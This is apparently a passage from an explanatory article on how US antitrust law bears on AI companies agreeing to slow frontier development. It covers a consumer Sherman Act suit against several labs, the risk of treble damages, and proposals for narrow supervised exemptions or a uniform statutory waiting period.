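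Companies may still make the same choice independently, even if each knows what the others are doing. They may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all. So the July statement and Anthropic's waiting period are both on safe legal ground. A private promise between Anthropic and OpenAI to wait 60 days would be far riskier. Courts usually judge agreements on safety standards, like those the accord's signers plan to discuss, by a more lenient test that weighs benefits against harm to competition.

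Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because executives can publicly endorse the same idea without making one. OpenAI could cite Altman's remark as evidence that it was acting independently, while the plaintiffs could cite it as evidence that the company was willing to coordinate without permission.

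Even a weak antitrust case could discourage restraint, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses and company lawyers may advise executives to stop discussing the pace of AI development at all. Nuclear-armed governments never had this problem. Bush could publicly invite Gorbachev to match his nuclear withdrawals, while American regulators have pursued companies merely for inviting a competitor to collude.

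Amodei wants government help with legally difficult forms of coordination. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks. A broad exemption would be dangerous, since companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices or agree on which products to withhold. A narrow one could cover only specified limits on dangerous research, expire after a year or two, and require a government official to attend every meeting and publish a record. Evaluators could report each company's compliance to the government, so competitors would not learn one another's plans.

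A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need a deal with its rivals. Until Congress passes one, a company can adopt its own limit, publish the terms and let evaluators confirm that it complies. It has to be more careful about promising to extend the limit if a particular competitor does the same. Such a promise would be a natural next step in arms control, but an antitrust lawyer might see it as an offer to collude.
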